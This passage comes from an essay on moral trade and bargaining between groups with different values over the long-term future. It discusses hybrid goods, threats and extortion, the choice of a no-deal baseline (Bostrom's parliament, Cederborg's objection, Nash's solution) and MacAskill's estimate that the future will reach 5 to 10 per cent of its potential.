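The environmentalists want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems, which takes 1 unit. They have no use for their other 49, so they can give those to the utilitarians in return for a small favour, such as help guarding the Earth. The result would be much the same if the utilitarians had started with everything, because they could satisfy the environmentalists completely by giving up 1 per cent. Forethought therefore recommends making sure that people who are easy to satisfy get at least a small share.

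In the second case, every unit one group gains is one the other loses, so the groups have nothing to trade and the frontier is a straight line. Maximising a weighted sum would give all 100 units to whichever group had even a slightly larger weight. Forethought thinks more groups might come to have such values, because people who grow very rich satisfy their limited wants first and are left with unlimited ones, such as a desire to collect galaxies.

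Groups with unlimited wants can still trade if the units differ. Suppose 50 units are available now and 50 in a century. The hedonists value an early unit twice as much as a late one, while the lovers of wisdom value both equally. If each group starts with 25 of each kind, each has 50 per cent of the value it would get from having all the units. If the hedonists then swap their 25 late units for 20 early ones, they rise to 60 per cent and the lovers of wisdom to 55. Groups can also gain from trade when they care about different places or have different attitudes to risk. But these gains are much smaller than in the first case.

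### Hybrid goods

A *hybrid good* serves two sets of values at once. The hedonists want bliss and the other group wants wisdom, so they might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each unit spent on such beings gives each group 0.9 of what it would get from a unit spent in its own way. If they spend all 100 units on these beings, each group gets 90 per cent of what it would get from spending all 100 in its own way.

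Two groups of equal size both gain from a hybrid only if each gets more than half as much value from it, per unit of resources, as from its own ideal, because each could otherwise spend half the resources on that ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many hybrids would meet this condition. They think the best experiences are so much better than the rest that the great majority produce less than half as much value for the same resources. A compromise between two very particular ideals would then probably be poor by both standards.

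Similar values don't guarantee a good hybrid either. Two groups who worship different gods may agree that worship is what matters most in life, but no single act of worship honours both gods. Each group may gain more from a deal with environmentalists than from a deal with the other.

A good hybrid, where one exists, can help the weaker side most. Suppose the hedonists control 95 units and the lovers of wisdom only 5. The hedonists would refuse to spend everything on the hybrid, because that would reduce them from 95 per cent to 90. But if the two groups spend 30 units on it and the hedonists use the other 70 as they like, the hedonists reach 97 per cent and the lovers of wisdom reach 27 per cent, more than five times what they had.

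### A thousand times as much to share

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people will compromise more easily when there is much more to go round. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he considers a thousandfold increase in resources and looks for futures that more or less everyone would strongly prefer. In a 2024 essay with the same title, he argues that the prospect of such growth weakens the incentive for greed, even though each unit can still go to only one side. He adds that anyone who tries to seize a huge share risks a conflict that could destroy more than they stood to gain.

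Suppose a group gains one point whenever its resources grow tenfold. There are 100 units of resources, and the group can either take 50 or try to seize 99 and be left with 1 if it fails. Compared with taking 50, it would gain 0.3 points if it succeeded and lose 1.7 if it failed, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 15 per cent.

If the total is a thousand times larger, seizing 99 per cent of it still adds only 0.3 points, but failure means losing 4.7, because an equal share has become so valuable. The attempt is then worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 6 per cent.

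A group that values every unit equally, by contrast, should try to seize 99 per cent whenever it has a better than even chance of success, both before and after the growth. Growth therefore makes cooperation more attractive to people whose wants can be satisfied, but may not make it much more attractive to groups like the hedonists and the lovers of wisdom.

The record so far is not very encouraging for the hope that people with more than enough for themselves will spend the rest on others. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Because they reinvest much of their income, philanthropy makes up a larger share of what they actually spend, perhaps 20 to 50 per cent.

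### Threats

Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably consider the world worse than if Alice had never existed.

Once Alice has committed to the threat, paying her is a Pareto improvement on not paying, since both prefer it. To explain what is wrong with the deal, we have to compare it with a baseline in which she never made the threat. The recycling agreement, by contrast, leaves both people better off than if they had never met.

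Threats do even more damage when people carry them out. Suppose people spend 1 per cent of all resources on the worst things they have threatened to do. If harms and benefits count equally, the future loses only 2 per cent of its value, 1 per cent from the harm and 1 per cent because those resources did no good. If harms count 100 times as much, the benefits are worth 99 and the harm −100, so the total is −1 and the future is worse than nothing.

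Laws against blackmail and extortion prevent some of this, but many threats fall outside them, and Forethought isn't sure that a legal system that reliably prevented the worst threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. It also suspects that people with good values would be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who would. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats closely. There is little public writing on the subject, partly because explaining how threats work could encourage them.

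### What happens if nobody agrees

The outcome of a negotiation depends heavily on what happens if it fails. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that someone unsure which ethical theory is right could imagine a parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain. Arbital's argument that a small group could prevent cruelty to animals drew on this model. In Bostrom's original version, each delegate has a random chance of becoming dictator if the parliament reaches no agreement.

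Thomas Cederborg objected that this baseline gives enormous power to anyone who wants to do harm. Suppose 99 people in 100 would create a heaven for everyone, worth 1 to each of them, while the last person would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100. An empty universe is worth 0. For each of the 99, a random dictator is then worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

so they would prefer an empty universe to a failed negotiation. They would accept any deal that gave them more than nothing, and the hundredth person could demand almost everything in return for not creating hell. He isn't bluffing, either. He really wants the hell, so a rule against making threats as a negotiating tactic would not stop him.

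Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He thinks it is reason enough not to start from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't be relied on to notice the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

People may still get more than the least they would accept. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the baseline. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a paper on cooperation between agents with different values, compares this with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. It concludes that Nash's solution may be a good Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

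Suppose the hundredth person would be almost as happy to spend all the resources on monuments to himself, which nobody else likes or minds. If the 99 get a share *m* of the resources for their heaven, they each gain *m* + 0.01 over the random-dictator baseline. He starts from 0.01, because he has a 1 per cent chance of getting everything his way, so he gains 0.99 − *m*. Nash's solution maximises

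(*m* + 0.01)⁹⁹ × (0.99 − *m*)

and the answer is *m* = 0.98. The next table repeats the calculation for other baselines.

| If there is no deal | Worth to each of the 99 | Their share under Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| A random person becomes dictator | −0.01 | 98% |
| Nobody may use any resources | 0 | 99% |
| Everyone controls an equal share and may use it to create hell | −0.01 | 98% |
| Everyone controls an equal share but may not harm others | 0.99 | 99% |

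Nash's solution gives the 99 nearly everything in all four cases. But under the first three baselines they would settle for almost nothing, so the hundredth person could leave them with very little if he could make a single final offer. Only the ban on harm protects them however the bargaining goes.

The protection that Nash's solution gives the 99 is also fragile. If hell were 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the random-dictator baseline would be worth −99.01 to each of them, and the solution would give the hundredth person everything. The protection also depends on counting people separately. If the 99 bargained as a single bloc with the hundredth person, they would get only 49 per cent even in the original case.

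A baseline without harm is therefore attractive, but someone has to decide what counts as harm. Nearly everyone would count hell. Ben might also count missionaries who divide his village, and Ana might count a village that stops its members from leaving. Starting from the world as it is would avoid the question, and would give the hundredth person much less power, since he can't currently create a hell for everyone. But in 1833 that baseline favoured the slaveholders. Here too, the choice of baseline depends on a view about what people are entitled to.

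### Who bargains, and when

Trade helps only people who have something to trade. Suppose one person in a million holds a certain view. Today that is about 8,000 people, some of whom could probably get part of what they want. If 100 people controlled all the world's resources, and each was as likely as anyone else to hold the view, the chance that even one of them held it would be about 1 in 10,000. Forethought therefore regards concentrated power as a serious obstacle to reaching a good future through trade.

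A majority can also prevent trade by banning what a minority values. Most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't much want but a few value highly. If the best things in life were equally unpopular, the majority could vote to ban them and lose almost nothing. This risk applies especially to the procedural answer, because a vote measures how many people object to something but not how much the others would lose without it.

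The timing of a bargain also matters, because many people today mainly want things they could eventually have enough of. A bargain now could satisfy them with few resources, as with the environmentalists. Once they are rich, they may mostly want things they can never have enough of, which would leave less to trade. People also don't yet know what they will want after reflection. This is a little like Rawls's original position, because someone who doesn't know which side she will end up on has a reason to accept a procedure that is fair to both.

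But an early bargain is a problem for anyone who trusts idealised preferences, because people would make it before they had reflected. Ana might give up what she would later have valued most. She and Ben could instead start by agreeing only on a procedure for dividing resources later, but Ben might back out once he knew what he stood to lose.

### An estimate of 5 to 10 per cent

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. The arguments about trade and convergence raised his estimate closer to 10 per cent, and after analysing them in more depth he settled on 5 to 10 per cent. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, his summary of the essay, he says that partial convergence and trade together are enough to put the figure comfortably above 1 per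 cent, at least if we set aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale, a condition he calls "a big caveat".

The estimate affects what people should work on. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and the future would be 10 per cent as good as it could be if it does. Raising that 10 per cent to 12.5 per cent would then do as much good as removing every risk to survival. But if people were almost certain to converge on a near-best society, survival would be nearly all that mattered. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* examines such convergence as one of three arguments for the view that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or extremely good.

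In MacAskill's essays, 100 per cent means the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Identifying that future requires a standard of value. MacAskill writes as though one moral view is correct, and suggests that readers who doubt this can substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. Ana and Ben would then each have their own 100 per cent, and the same future could score 90 for one and 5 for the other. So we can't use the estimate to judge how good the future will be for humanity unless we already know how to combine their scores.

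The same reader doubted that blackmail would remain a problem if there are moral truths, because more intelligent people should become better at judging how confident to be in their moral views. That would help with people who make threats in the service of a mistaken ideal, but not with Alice, who could know that hurting animals is wrong and not care. Another reader asked why there should be only one superintelligent AI, and thought that several with different goals would make clashes over values much more complex. If so, more parties would be bargaining, and one of them might be like the hundredth person.
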